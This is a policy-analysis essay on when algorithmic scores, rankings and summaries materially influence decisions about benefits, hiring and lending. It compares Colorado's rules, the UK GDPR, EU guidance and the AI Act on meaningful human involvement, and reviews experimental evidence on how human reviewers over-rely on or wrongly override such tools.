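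In the example, a council might find the score worth buying even though it left 93 decisions in 100 unchanged. This also casts doubt on an argument in Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026). The law firm expects most outputs to pass Colorado's threshold, because otherwise an organisation would have no reason to use the tool. That makes sense for the tool as a whole, but if the law requires an effect on the individual decision, the tool's usefulness does not show that a particular output had that effect.

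The three tests would protect different numbers of people. If the council's procedure requires the score, all 150 refused claimants pass the step test. Only 60 pass the outcome test. The weight test probably covers most of those 60 and some of the other 90, because an officer can rely heavily on a score even when he would have refused the claim without it.

A real council would struggle to fill in the table. If it hid the scores from half its officers and gave both halves comparable claims, it would learn that officers refuse 10% of claims without the scores and 15% with them. It would not learn how many claims would be refused either way, so the number of refusals that depend on the score could be anything from 50 to 150 in every 1,000 claims.

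If different officers decided the same claims with and without the score, the results would show the overlap, but they would also reflect ordinary disagreement between officers. Two officers who never see a score might each refuse 100 claims but have only 95 of those in common, so they would differ on ten claims. The council would have to allow for such differences before attributing all 70 changes to the software.

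### Queues and forecasts

When a score is used only to put claims in order, the officer who decides them may never see it, in which case it plays no part in his reasoning. The result of the outcome test then depends on how many claims he can get through. If the council decides every new claim by Friday, the order affects only how long people wait. But if it has 1,000 existing claims and time to check 200 this year, the order determines whom it checks. A tenant ranked 150th whose benefit an officer cuts after the check would have kept it for the year if she had been ranked 250th.

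The securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, asked Colorado to recognise that sorting cases for human review does not materially influence a decision (*Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Draft Rules September 3 2026*, 2026). That is reasonable if humans eventually examine every case in the same way, but not if they stop after the first 200. The Colorado bill similarly exempts "administrative routing" only where it does not materially influence access or eligibility. It separately exempts activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, and this could put many risk scores for benefit claims outside the law, whatever their effect.

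Reviewing the cut may not help the tenant ranked 150th, because the reviewer should confirm the decision if her payments really were too high. Her grievance is that the council picked her and not her neighbour, perhaps for a bad reason. Only someone who examines the scoring across many claimants could establish whether the reason was bad.

CCIA raised the more remote case of software that forecasts that a shift will need 40 workers. The forty-first worker gets no shift, so the forecast passes the outcome test, although it contains no judgement about her. The presumption of influence in Colorado's drafts covers only outputs that pertain to the individual. This limit makes sense for a right to human review, because nothing in her file could change the forecast.

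### Shortlists

When a tool ranks an applicant fifth on a shortlist and a manager then rejects them, the case is harder than when nobody reads the application.

The outcome test depends on what the manager would have done without the tool. She might have read every application, or only the first 20 to arrive, in which case she might never have seen this applicant's. The tool may have helped the applicant by putting her on the list and then hurt her by ranking her fifth. The weight test is more useful here, because an investigator can compare how long the manager spent on each application and check whether she ever chose someone low on the list.

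National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) reports that Colorado's October draft presumed a tool had influenced a decision if it ranked applicants from "strongest" to "weakest", even without giving them numbers. The draft made the same presumption about a promotion score, even if the manager also interviewed every candidate and read their files. An employer that hired from a staffing firm's AI-made shortlist would be responsible for complying with the law.

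The department adopted its rules on 19 November. According to Barnes & Thornburg, an output may materially influence a decision under the rules when the decision-maker reviews it or when it filters, organises or narrows the information they consider. The firm gives the example of a manager who mainly interviews the highest-ranked candidates.

### A language model's summary

Suppose the tenant's file is 60 pages long, and the officer reads a one-page summary written by a language model. The summary lists her wages accurately but omits a letter from her employer explaining that it paid her twice in March by mistake. The officer concludes that she earns too much and refuses a claim he would have paid if he had read the letter.

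The summary passes the outcome test, and the officer relied on little else. But the Colorado bill exempts tools that people use "solely" to summarise, organise or present information for human review. This exemption makes sense for software that puts bank statements in date order, but less sense here, because what a summary leaves out can decide a case just as a score can.

The drafts narrowed the gap somewhat. They presumed influence when a system produced an "other inference", defined to include any opinion or characterisation. If the summary had called the tenant's account of her income "inconsistent", the council could hardly have claimed that the tool only summarised. But the accurate summary that left out the letter contains no such opinion, so the exemption would probably still apply. A test based on whether the officer also looked at the original documents would protect the tenant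 better than one based on the kind of text the software produced.

### A score that confirms the officer's view

An officer reads the tenant's file, decides to refuse because her wages are too high, and then sees a score of 82. The refusal, one of the 90 in the table, fails the outcome test because he had decided before he saw the score.

The score may still have affected what the officer did next. With it, he felt sure enough to sign without telephoning her about the double payment in March, which he might otherwise have done. If the call would have changed his mind, the score altered the outcome, even though he would sincerely say it only confirmed his opinion. The Colorado bill's words about altering how a decision is made could cover this, but only if someone can show that he would otherwise have called.

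According to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026), some participants at Colorado's rulemaking hearing on 26 October wanted the rules to depend on whether the human had relied on the AI tool. Others supported presuming that certain types of output had influenced the decision.

### Who must prove influence

The tenant does not know her score, when the officer saw it, or what else he read. The Explanatory Report acknowledges in paragraph 97 that affected people may lack the information they need to exercise their rights, but its commentary does not settle who must prove that a system substantially informed a decision.

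Under SB 947, once someone shows that an employer used an automated system in a dismissal, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the law's requirements. The law does not define "primarily", but this is less of an obstacle for the worker because the employer bears the risk of the uncertainty.

Colorado's drafts presumed that an AI system had substantially informed a decision if its output, such as a score, concerned the individual, the decision-maker saw that output or received information screened by it, and the decision was consistent with it. An organisation could rebut this presumption. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports the department's view that the Act does not apply to state and local governments. On that view, a council could not have been a defendant, but private lenders, landlords and employers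 could.

Crenshaw objects that this presumption confuses correlation with causation. It applies whenever a trained reviewer independently reaches the same answer as an accurate tool, so it discourages organisations from investing in human judgement. In the thousand-claim example, if every refused claimant had a high score, the presumption would apply to all 150 refusals, and it would be wrong about 90 of them by the outcome test.

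The presumption does have the drawback raised in the objection, but requiring claimants to prove influence has one too. Nobody can tell from the score and the refusal alone whether a particular claimant is among the 60 or the 90. If she had to prove influence on the balance of probabilities, she could show only a 40% chance, and all 60 people whose refusals depended on the score could lose. The presumption places the task of separating the two groups on the organisation because it controls the records.

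Shifting the burden of proof to the organisation would achieve little if the organisation could meet it with general statistics. A council could win every case by showing that most refusals, 90 out of 150, would have happened without the score. The organisation should therefore have to produce evidence about the individual decision.

The phrase "consistent with the outcome" can also be unclear. A recommendation to refuse is consistent with a refusal, but a score of 55 out of 100 could be consistent with a refusal or an approval. Unless the organisation has decided in advance what its scores mean, the presumption will be easiest to apply to tools that make explicit recommendations.

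### Records that could settle the question

The best evidence in Colorado's August notice was a judgement that the decision-maker recorded before seeing the output. If the officer enters "refuse, wages above the limit" and still refuses after opening the score, the council has good evidence that the score did not change his view. The tenant has good evidence that it did if the officer entered "pay" before opening the score and refused afterwards. A year of these paired entries would fill in the table of 1,000 claims without the confusion caused by comparing different officers.

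This procedure takes extra time, and an officer who knows that a score is coming may not think hard about his first entry. It also does not work when software has already chosen which claims or documents he sees. The council could test for those effects by withholding the software's help in a random sample of cases, though this would show a pattern across cases and not the reason for any one refusal.

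The October draft added two useful kinds of evidence, according to Mondaq: whether internal materials included instructions for staff to treat the output as authoritative, and whether the system used data that the decision-maker could not reasonably review or replicate. An officer who cannot see why a claim scored 82 may still assess the payslips himself, but he cannot check the score.

A fixed rule does not by itself show that a decision was independent of an AI system. AFSA, the consumer-credit trade association, argued in its *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Proposed Rules 9.4.2026* (2026) that a documented and consistently applied rule, such as a minimum credit score, often governs a lending decision and should rebut the presumption. Colorado's own example was a minimum grade average for students, which can be independent of the AI system. But if an automated system produced the credit score,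 the rule turns that system's output into the decision, however consistently it is applied, as with the council that refuses everyone above 80.

The Colorado bill requires organisations to keep compliance records for at least three years. It mentions software versions and change logs, which would identify the program that produced a score but not show how the officer used it. The August draft required much more when a person later re-examined a decision, including timestamps, the evidence available to the reviewer and a written justification (Duane Morris, 2026). The same details about the first decision would help show whether the officer had opened the payslips before he refused. The written justification is the least reliable of these records, because an officer may not realise how much the score influenced him.

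Mondaq notes that an output's influence is harder to document when the output is difficult to reproduce. A council that uses a language model to summarise case files would therefore also have to save the exact summary that the officer read. That summary might omit an employer's letter that the model would include the next time it summarised the file.

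## Meaningful human involvement

Human involvement takes a decision outside the European and British rules on solely automated decisions only if that involvement is "meaningful", as regulators put it, rather than a formality. For his involvement to be meaningful, the officer who decides the tenant's claim needs competence, the authority to reach a different result, information beyond the system's output, enough time, and freedom from pressure to agree with the system. He must also use his own judgement.

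### Removing one condition at a time

Suppose an experienced officer spends an hour on the tenant's file and concludes that the council should pay her, but he can only add a note to the file and the refusal goes out anyway. He lacks only the authority to change the decision, but without it his involvement is not meaningful. The exams regulator Ofqual had advisers in a similar position in 2020, when it used an algorithm to standardise grades and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

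An organisation can also give a reviewer formal authority to change a decision but no practical way to use it. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the example of a manager who receives an automated alert about an underperforming employee. The manager sees at once that the alert is linked to the wrong person, but has never received instructions for changing anything in the system. By contrast, an officer who cannot change a result may still be meaningfully involved if he can send the case to a supervisor who has the power to change it and who considers his reasons.

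An officer deciding housing benefit claims needs to understand both the benefit rules and the software, but the rules matter more. He cannot decide a claim without knowing them. If he knows the rules but not what the software's score measures, he can still decide well by working through the evidence and ignoring the score. His ignorance becomes a problem when he relies on the score, for instance because he thinks a score of 82 means an 82% chance of fraud. Where nobody can master both subjects, as may happen in medicine, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests a team that includes someone with expertise in evaluating the algorithm.

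An officer who sees only the score and the data behind it can check how the software reached the score but may miss facts that were never in the data. In one of the Dutch examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late after a dentist appointment. In another, an address field is empty because the person's address is protected, and the algorithm draws the wrong conclusion. Involvement without access to such facts is not meaningful if they could change the result. But asking the tenant for another six months of bank statements burdens her, and if the only question is whether she filed her claim by a certain date, the officer needs only the date stamp.

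A minimum review time is hard to set because claims differ. An officer with an eight-hour day and a quota of 80 claims has six minutes for each, whereas the DWP allowed 57 minutes for a full check of a housing-benefit claim. Six minutes may be plenty for a claim that plainly fails, but it is too little for a 60-page file. The average therefore matters less than whether the officer can spend an hour on a difficult claim without being penalised for missing the quota. The Dutch draft cites research on content moderators at a large social network, who typically had only a few seconds for each item. The researcher concluded that the company employed them partly to give the impression of human agency where there was very little.

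Staff at Poland's public employment offices had the authority to correct the profile that an algorithm gave each jobseeker, but they rarely overrode it. According to their handbook, the system recorded every change, and one of them recalled a trainer warning that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves. A determined counsellor could still have overridden the algorithm, and her involvement would have been meaningful. But jobseekers could not choose their counsellor, so the arrangement gave little protection to those whose counsellor was less determined.

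Well-meant monitoring can create the same pressure. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, recommends analysing every override and auditing a sample of all decisions, for example 10%. An institution that did both would examine all of an officer's disagreements with the system but perhaps only a tenth of the agreements, which would give an officer who disliked scrutiny a reason to agree. Overrides are still worth studying because they can reveal faults in the software, but the institution could reduce the pressure by having someone other than the officer's manager study them.

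Finally, an officer may have the full file, a free hour and a supportive manager, but see the 82 and press "refuse" without opening anything. The council has given him everything he needs, but the tenant still receives the software's decision. Under a legal test based only on working conditions, this would count as meaningful involvement.

Authority and the use of judgement are therefore essential. The other four conditions make good judgement possible, and more of one can sometimes make up for less of another. For example, an officer who does not know how to check an assessment can redo it if he has enough time.

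### The official tests

The EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, which the Dutch draft quotes, say that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". Its oversight of a decision must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

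Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament did not define "meaningful", but it required anyone who applies the test to consider how far profiling produced the decision. The tenant's score is profiling, so heavy reliance on it would make it harder for the council to show meaningful involvement. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify cases in which involvement is or is not meaningful. The *Data Protection Act 2018* contains the same definition, duty and ministerial power for decisions by the police and other law-enforcement bodies.

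The ICO's interpretation is in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance of 31 March in which ADM stands for automated decision-making. The person should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
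- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based

The person should meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. The involvement must also come before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should keep a record of that involvement. A review that the tenant requests afterwards, which ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls human intervention, cannot turn a solely automated decision into a human one.

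The guidance is apparently still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO indicated that the final version would follow in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a 13 November report on online advertising, describes the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027.

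California's privacy regulations set three conditions for human involvement. The person must know how to interpret and use the system's output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining automated decision-making* that businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027.

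| Condition | EU authorities, 2018 | ICO draft | California | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft | EDPS checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in practice as well as on paper | Yes, stated in the job description |
| Competence | Yes | Understands the system's logic, limits and risks | Can interpret and use the output | Knows the field and broadly how the system works | Training and a list of required skills |
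| Information | All relevant data | Data and factors behind the decision | Output and other relevant information | Can add facts that the system lacks | Explanations, and grounds that staff can trace |
| Time | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Enough for the decision at stake | A maximum workload for each shift |
| Freedom from pressure | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | No punishment for mistakes when overriding | No reprisal for halting the system |
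| Use of judgement | More than a token gesture | Actual effect on the outcome | Must analyse the information | Planted errors and decisions without the system | Planted errors and decisions without the system |

The three tests that decide whether legal safeguards apply omit time and pressure, the conditions an employer is most tempted to neglect. The ICO says its list is not exhaustive, so it could still consider them. It did so in 2019, when it said staff must be confident nobody will penalise them for overriding an AI system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). Restoring that point would strengthen the final guidance.

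The tests also differ on what information the reviewer must consider. One of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement is an HR manager who reviews data from a clocking-in system and then warns an employee for lateness. If she looked only at that data, she would not learn that the employee was late because of a dentist's appointment. She could satisfy the ICO's wording, which refers to the data "on which the decision was based", but would fail California's test if she ignored other relevant information. California is more lenient on competence. An officer there could pass by knowing that a high score means a claimant's details have probably changed, even without knowing how the software produces the score.

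The Dutch and EDPS documents are more demanding partly because they are advice. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says its draft is not a checklist and that not every question suits every process. The authority's *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) announced the final version in July, with questions under the same four headings as the draft: people, technology and design, process, and governance.

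The EDPS's 2025 paper on oversight defines human oversight as meaningful if it actively improves the quality of the system's decisions. That definition relies too much on results. An officer who checks 50 claims thoroughly and finds the software was right each time has not improved any decisions, but he was meaningfully involved in all 50. The paper's practical advice is better. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume the process is automated and apply effective oversight accordingly.

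A meaningful human assessment can also follow an automated selection, as in the queue version of the tenant's case, where software chooses the claim and an officer decides it. *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), an opinion by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens for the Dutch tax ministry, accepts automated risk selection without a specific law if a meaningful human assessment follows and certain other conditions are met.

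### Uber and Ola in court

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that its employees played much more than a symbolic part in decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that a specialist team in Kraków had investigated and that two employees had to agree before it cut off a driver, which a lower court had accepted in 2021. But nobody from Uber had spoken to the drivers in person about the allegations, and the company had not explained the employees' qualifications or level of knowledge.

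The judges looked for evidence that the staff had the necessary information and competence, and would not infer either from the existence of a team. Uber lost because it held the records of what its staff did and failed to show that they had done enough. The judges did not establish that the employees in Kraków had ignored the evidence. A council in Uber's position would need to show more than the officer's signature on the refusal.

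The court also ruled on Ola, another ride-hailing company, on the same day. It treated Ola's use of drivers' fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles as automated decision-making. In both cases the judges considered each kind of decision separately. A company that employs people to investigate fraud may still allocate rides or deduct money automatically.

In August 2026 the Dutch authority reached a harsher conclusion about other Uber deactivations, and fined the company €824,990,000 over decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The French regulator, which had received the drivers' complaint, wrote that the Dutch authority had found a "complete absence of human intervention" (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). According to a summary from the board of EU data protection authorities, Uber automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated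 those whose ratings stayed low (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber replied that it had never automated a permanent deactivation (Stanciuc, *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions*, 2026). It has appealed, so the courts may have to examine its account of human involvement again.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the design of high-risk systems, which include many tools for deciding benefit claims and ranking job applicants. These systems must be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret their output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the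 support they need.

The original Act would have applied these duties to listed uses such as benefits, recruitment and biometric identification from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

Article 14(5) has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a security camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, so many of the most likely users could be exempt.

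The most important part of this rule is that the two people must check separately. Suppose each person would catch two thirds of false matches. If they work independently and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one false match in nine. If the second person trusts the first, they will miss one in three, the same as one person would. Uber's two-person rule in Kraków might have persuaded the Amsterdam court if the company had shown what each employee did.

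The EDPS would extend the principle well beyond facial recognition. Its checklist recommends that more than one person independently oversee any decision with legal effects, which would include the decision to refuse the tenant. It also recommends recording how often those people disagree. If two officers agree on all of a thousand difficult claims, they may be copying each other.

### People in the decision and people over the system

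Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two roles that the phrase "human in the loop" often blurs. In a constitutive role, a person is part of the process, which cannot produce a decision without them. In a corrective role, the person stands outside a process that runs by itself, and can prevent or change its output. They compare the person in the constitutive role to a gate and the person in the corrective role to a switch.

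A procedure manual might use "human control" to describe two different arrangements. In the first, a council officer must approve each refusal of a claim. In the second, the software sends each refusal at five o'clock unless an officer stops it. Officers might do the same work under either arrangement on a normal day. If everyone at the council is off sick, however, claims pile up under the first arrangement, while the software still sends the refusals under the second.

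A person in a constitutive role may contribute nothing of value. In the one-click version, the officer must press the button before a refusal can go out, but he does not judge the claim. A manager in a corrective role who monitors the software closely and can stop it may protect claimants better. Baum and Laux therefore argue that well-designed oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act can give stronger protection than the human presence that the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require.

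However, they compare the best version of one rule with the weakest reading of the other. EU regulators have said since 2018 that token involvement is not enough under Article 22. A capable overseer may also never open the tenant's file, and the ICO's draft would treat that as a lack of human involvement in the decision about her. A council could therefore have excellent oversight of its software and still make solely automated decisions.

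The two-person rule for biometric matches also doesn't fit the distinction neatly. Baum and Laux hold that an overseer, as such, is not a necessary link in the decision, and that a mandatory sign-off is a gate the decision must pass. Article 14(5) forbids anyone from acting on a match until two people have confirmed it, so an article called "Human oversight" gives two people a constitutive role. Baum and Laux's scheme allows one person to hold both roles, but they warn that someone who helps run a process may lack the critical distance to oversee it. They suggest adding an independent overseer at a higher level, or designing the system to flag when the person's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

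Corrective roles also differ in timing. A person can intervene before an output takes effect, review past decisions to change future ones, or set limits in advance. Only the first can save the tenant from a wrong refusal. The person can intervene long after the system produces the output, as long as it has not yet taken effect. If the council holds all its refusals until Friday and a manager reads them that morning, she can still stop each one.

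The paper also distinguishes people who form their own view from people who have learned to think in the system's terms. A judge who weighs a risk score alongside her own legal reasoning is in the first group. A hospital clinician is in the second if she has worked with an early-warning system for so long that she sees danger in the patterns it was built to detect. Even when she overrides an alert, she relies on ideas that the system helped to form. A benefits officer could develop in the same way after years of seeing which claims score highly. He would have authority, time and the whole file, and would sincerely use his own judgement, but it would be a weaker check on the software than it appeared.

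Baum and Laux distinguish the two groups by whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgement independently. This test is too generous for a claimant's purposes. An officer who reads only a language model's summary passes it because he could have read the original 60 pages, but the tenant needs to know whether he actually read them.

### Why an override rate proves little

Organisations often cite their override rate as evidence that staff make the decisions themselves. The rate is easy to collect, and a rate of zero over thousands of difficult cases would be suspicious. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls the rate a starting point for further investigation, and simple arithmetic shows that it cannot be more than that.

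Suppose officers at each of three councils check 1,000 outputs and override 20, a rate of 2%. At the first council, the software is wrong in 3% of cases, and the officers catch two thirds of its errors. At the second, it is wrong in 20% of cases, and they catch a tenth of its errors. At the third, it is also wrong in 20% of cases, but the officers pick the outputs they override at random, to appear active.

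| Per 1,000 outputs | First council | Second council | Third council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 30 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs that officers override | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Correct outputs that officers override | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Total overrides | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 10 | 180 | 212 |

The third council's officers increase the number of mistakes, which would have been 200 with the software alone. If the software is wrong in 20% of cases and officers override it in 2%, they can correct at most a tenth of its errors, and fewer if some of their overrides are mistaken.

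The rate depends on three unknown quantities. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that officers override, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they override, then

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Many combinations of the three give an override rate of 2%. A high rate is also hard to interpret. If the first council's careful officers moved to the second council, they would override about 133 outputs in 1,000, because they would find many more errors there. The EDPS treats a need for frequent intervention as evidence that a system is defective and should not be used until its operator has fixed it.

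A council can measure *c* directly by planting outputs it knows are wrong and counting how many its officers catch. The Dutch draft calls this "mystery shopping". With 60 planted errors, the first council's officers should catch about 40, the second's about 6 and the third's about 1. Ten planted errors would usually be enough to distinguish the first two councils. The first council's officers, who catch two thirds of errors, would find three or fewer of the ten about one time in 50, and the second's, who catch a tenth, would find four or more about one time in 80.

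The result also helps to estimate how often the software is wrong. If officers rarely override correct outputs, dividing the override rate by the catch rate gives the software's error rate, which is 3% at the first council and 20% at the second. The council should also plant outputs it knows are correct, because otherwise officers who reject everything would get a perfect score. This would also reveal that officers at the third council override correct and incorrect outputs equally often.

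The planted errors must resemble real ones. An officer who notices that £1,200 has become £120,000 may still miss that a summary leaves out an employer's letter. Officers may also concentrate harder if they know they are being tested. The council has to remove the false cases before any letters go out. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make staff less willing to question an algorithm openly. Using the results to punish individual officers could therefore bring back the pressure to agree with the algorithm, which the council was trying to detect.

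## The effectiveness of human reviewers

Human reviewers improve on the software only if they correct more errors than they add. If a council's officers correct 20 of the software's errors but override more than 20 correct outputs, claimants as a whole would do better with the software alone. Reviewers can fail by accepting wrong outputs or by rejecting correct ones, and reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Telling reviewers to disagree with the software more often helps only if they can identify which outputs are wrong.

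Experiments have found both failures, though some participants avoided them. Almost all the participants were making the initial decision and saw the AI's output while deciding. Researchers have rarely tested reviewers who reopen a decision someone else has already made.

### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran one of the largest experiments on professionals. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier done timed sums and played a game about returning money. The professionals earned more if an applicant they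 had chosen performed well.

About a third of the professionals chose alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

Professionals who chose without a system's advice favoured women. Those with the fair system favoured neither sex, and those with the generic system favoured men despite the warning. Neither group followed its system closely. When a system graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always taking the advice. An employer who looked only at the override rate would have seen staff often disagreeing with the software, even though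 its bias was still changing whom they hired.

In the paper's statistics, personal preferences about gender and nationality had the same influence on people's choices whether they used the fair system, the generic one or neither. The software added its own bias to theirs without making theirs stronger. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that people overrode the fair system to suit their own prejudices.

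The professionals saw only six facts about each applicant, all of which the generic system also had. They had no extra information, such as a payslip the software had never processed, so the experiment gave them little chance to show what a well-informed person could add. In follow-up interviews, participants complained that they did not learn whether their decisions had turned out well. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

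Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI interactions in public sector decision making*, had already tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. In a simulated personnel decision, 904 people in the Netherlands were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern did not appear among 1,345 Dutch civil servants, who took part soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits. The researchers thought the scandal had made them more careful. AI advice did not strengthen prejudice among the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study either, and they had no such recent scandal to explain the result. These two large studies of working professionals do not establish selective adherence, though it remains a plausible risk.

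### Accepting wrong outputs

Members of the public can follow a biased system much more closely than the European professionals did. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés for jobs such as housekeeper and nurse practitioner. In each round, they had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for interview. Four candidates were qualified, two of them White and two from another racial group, and the fifth was plainly unqualified.

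For high-status jobs, participants without advice chose more White than non-White candidates about half the time. When a simulated AI system recommended only the White candidates, that figure rose to 90%, and when it recommended only the non-White candidates, it fell to 9%. The researchers also tested a milder bias, modelled on how real language models ranked résumés, and participants reproduced it almost exactly. Some participants rated the recommendations as poor, but extreme recommendations still shifted their choices.

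The four qualified résumés were equally good, so nobody had to pass over a better candidate to follow the advice. The experiment shows that a recommendation can settle a close call, but people might resist one that favoured a clearly worse candidate. Still, recruiters make many close calls, and always breaking ties in favour of one group is discrimination.

Wrong suggestions can also mislead experts on questions that have a right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very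 experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

These differences overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions presumably helped the radiologists with the other mammograms. A group with no suggestions would probably have scored in between. The tool's 30% error rate was also high, though a tool that is rarely wrong might make people even less watchful.

Human reviewers do not always stop trusting a system when they see evidence that contradicts it. The psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues asked doctors to treat fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. The doctors could see whether each patient recovered, and the results showed that the classification was meaningless. According to DHInsights, the doctors kept believing it, even in a second experiment in which the medicine had no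 effect, and they performed no better than lay people had in an earlier study.

A little extra work can also discourage reviewers from correcting errors. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked people to check an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. The experiment had 2,784 participants, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Participants made fewer corrections when they had to type the right value after flagging an error. A bonus payment made no meaningful difference. Attitude to AI mattered most, with sceptical participants catching errors more reliably than those who favoured it.

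The task was far simpler than deciding a benefit claim, but disagreeing required only typing one value. Disagreeing in a public office usually takes much more work, as it would for referees under the Nevada plan for unemployment rulings.

### Overriding correct outputs

Some experts give AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists did not perform better on average when given AI predictions, but did when given contextual information that the AI lacked. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of their own information, although the two overlapped.

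A benefits officer could make the same mistake by counting overlapping evidence twice. Suppose one claim in ten is wrong, and an unexplained bank deposit quadruples the odds that a claim is wrong. The deposit raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, or a probability of 31%. If the deposit also raised the software's score, and the officer treats the score as separate evidence of equal strength, he quadruples the odds again to 16:9, or 64%. He now believes the claim is probably wrong, although his only evidence is the deposit.

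Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid such errors, it would be best to assign each case to either a human or the AI, and rarely to a human with AI help. That advice conflicts with laws that try to involve a person in every decision. But it is based on diagnostic performance, and people affected by a decision, such as a tenant, may also want someone to hear their side.

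The best-known evidence that people override algorithms poorly comes from judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in a large American city, where judges saw a risk algorithm's recommendation and could override it. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers compared judges who received similar cases. In the 2023 working-paper version of *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

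*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes how the two groups differed in what appears to be the same study, covering 62 judges. The better judges were less likely to release defendants who faced violent charges against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address did little to predict misconduct. All the judges could see facts that the algorithm did not use, but only some picked the useful ones. If the 10% figure applies to these 62 judges, only about six were in the better group.

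An override can be justified even when it makes predictions less accurate. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises research by Stevenson and Doleac on risk scores in criminal sentencing in Virginia. Judges there gave young defendants lighter sentences despite their high risk scores, and public safety did not improve as the tool's designers had expected. A judge who thinks youth makes someone less blameworthy may accept that result. A benefits officer would find it harder to justify a less accurate decision in this way, because his main job is to establish whether the claimant qualifies under the rules.

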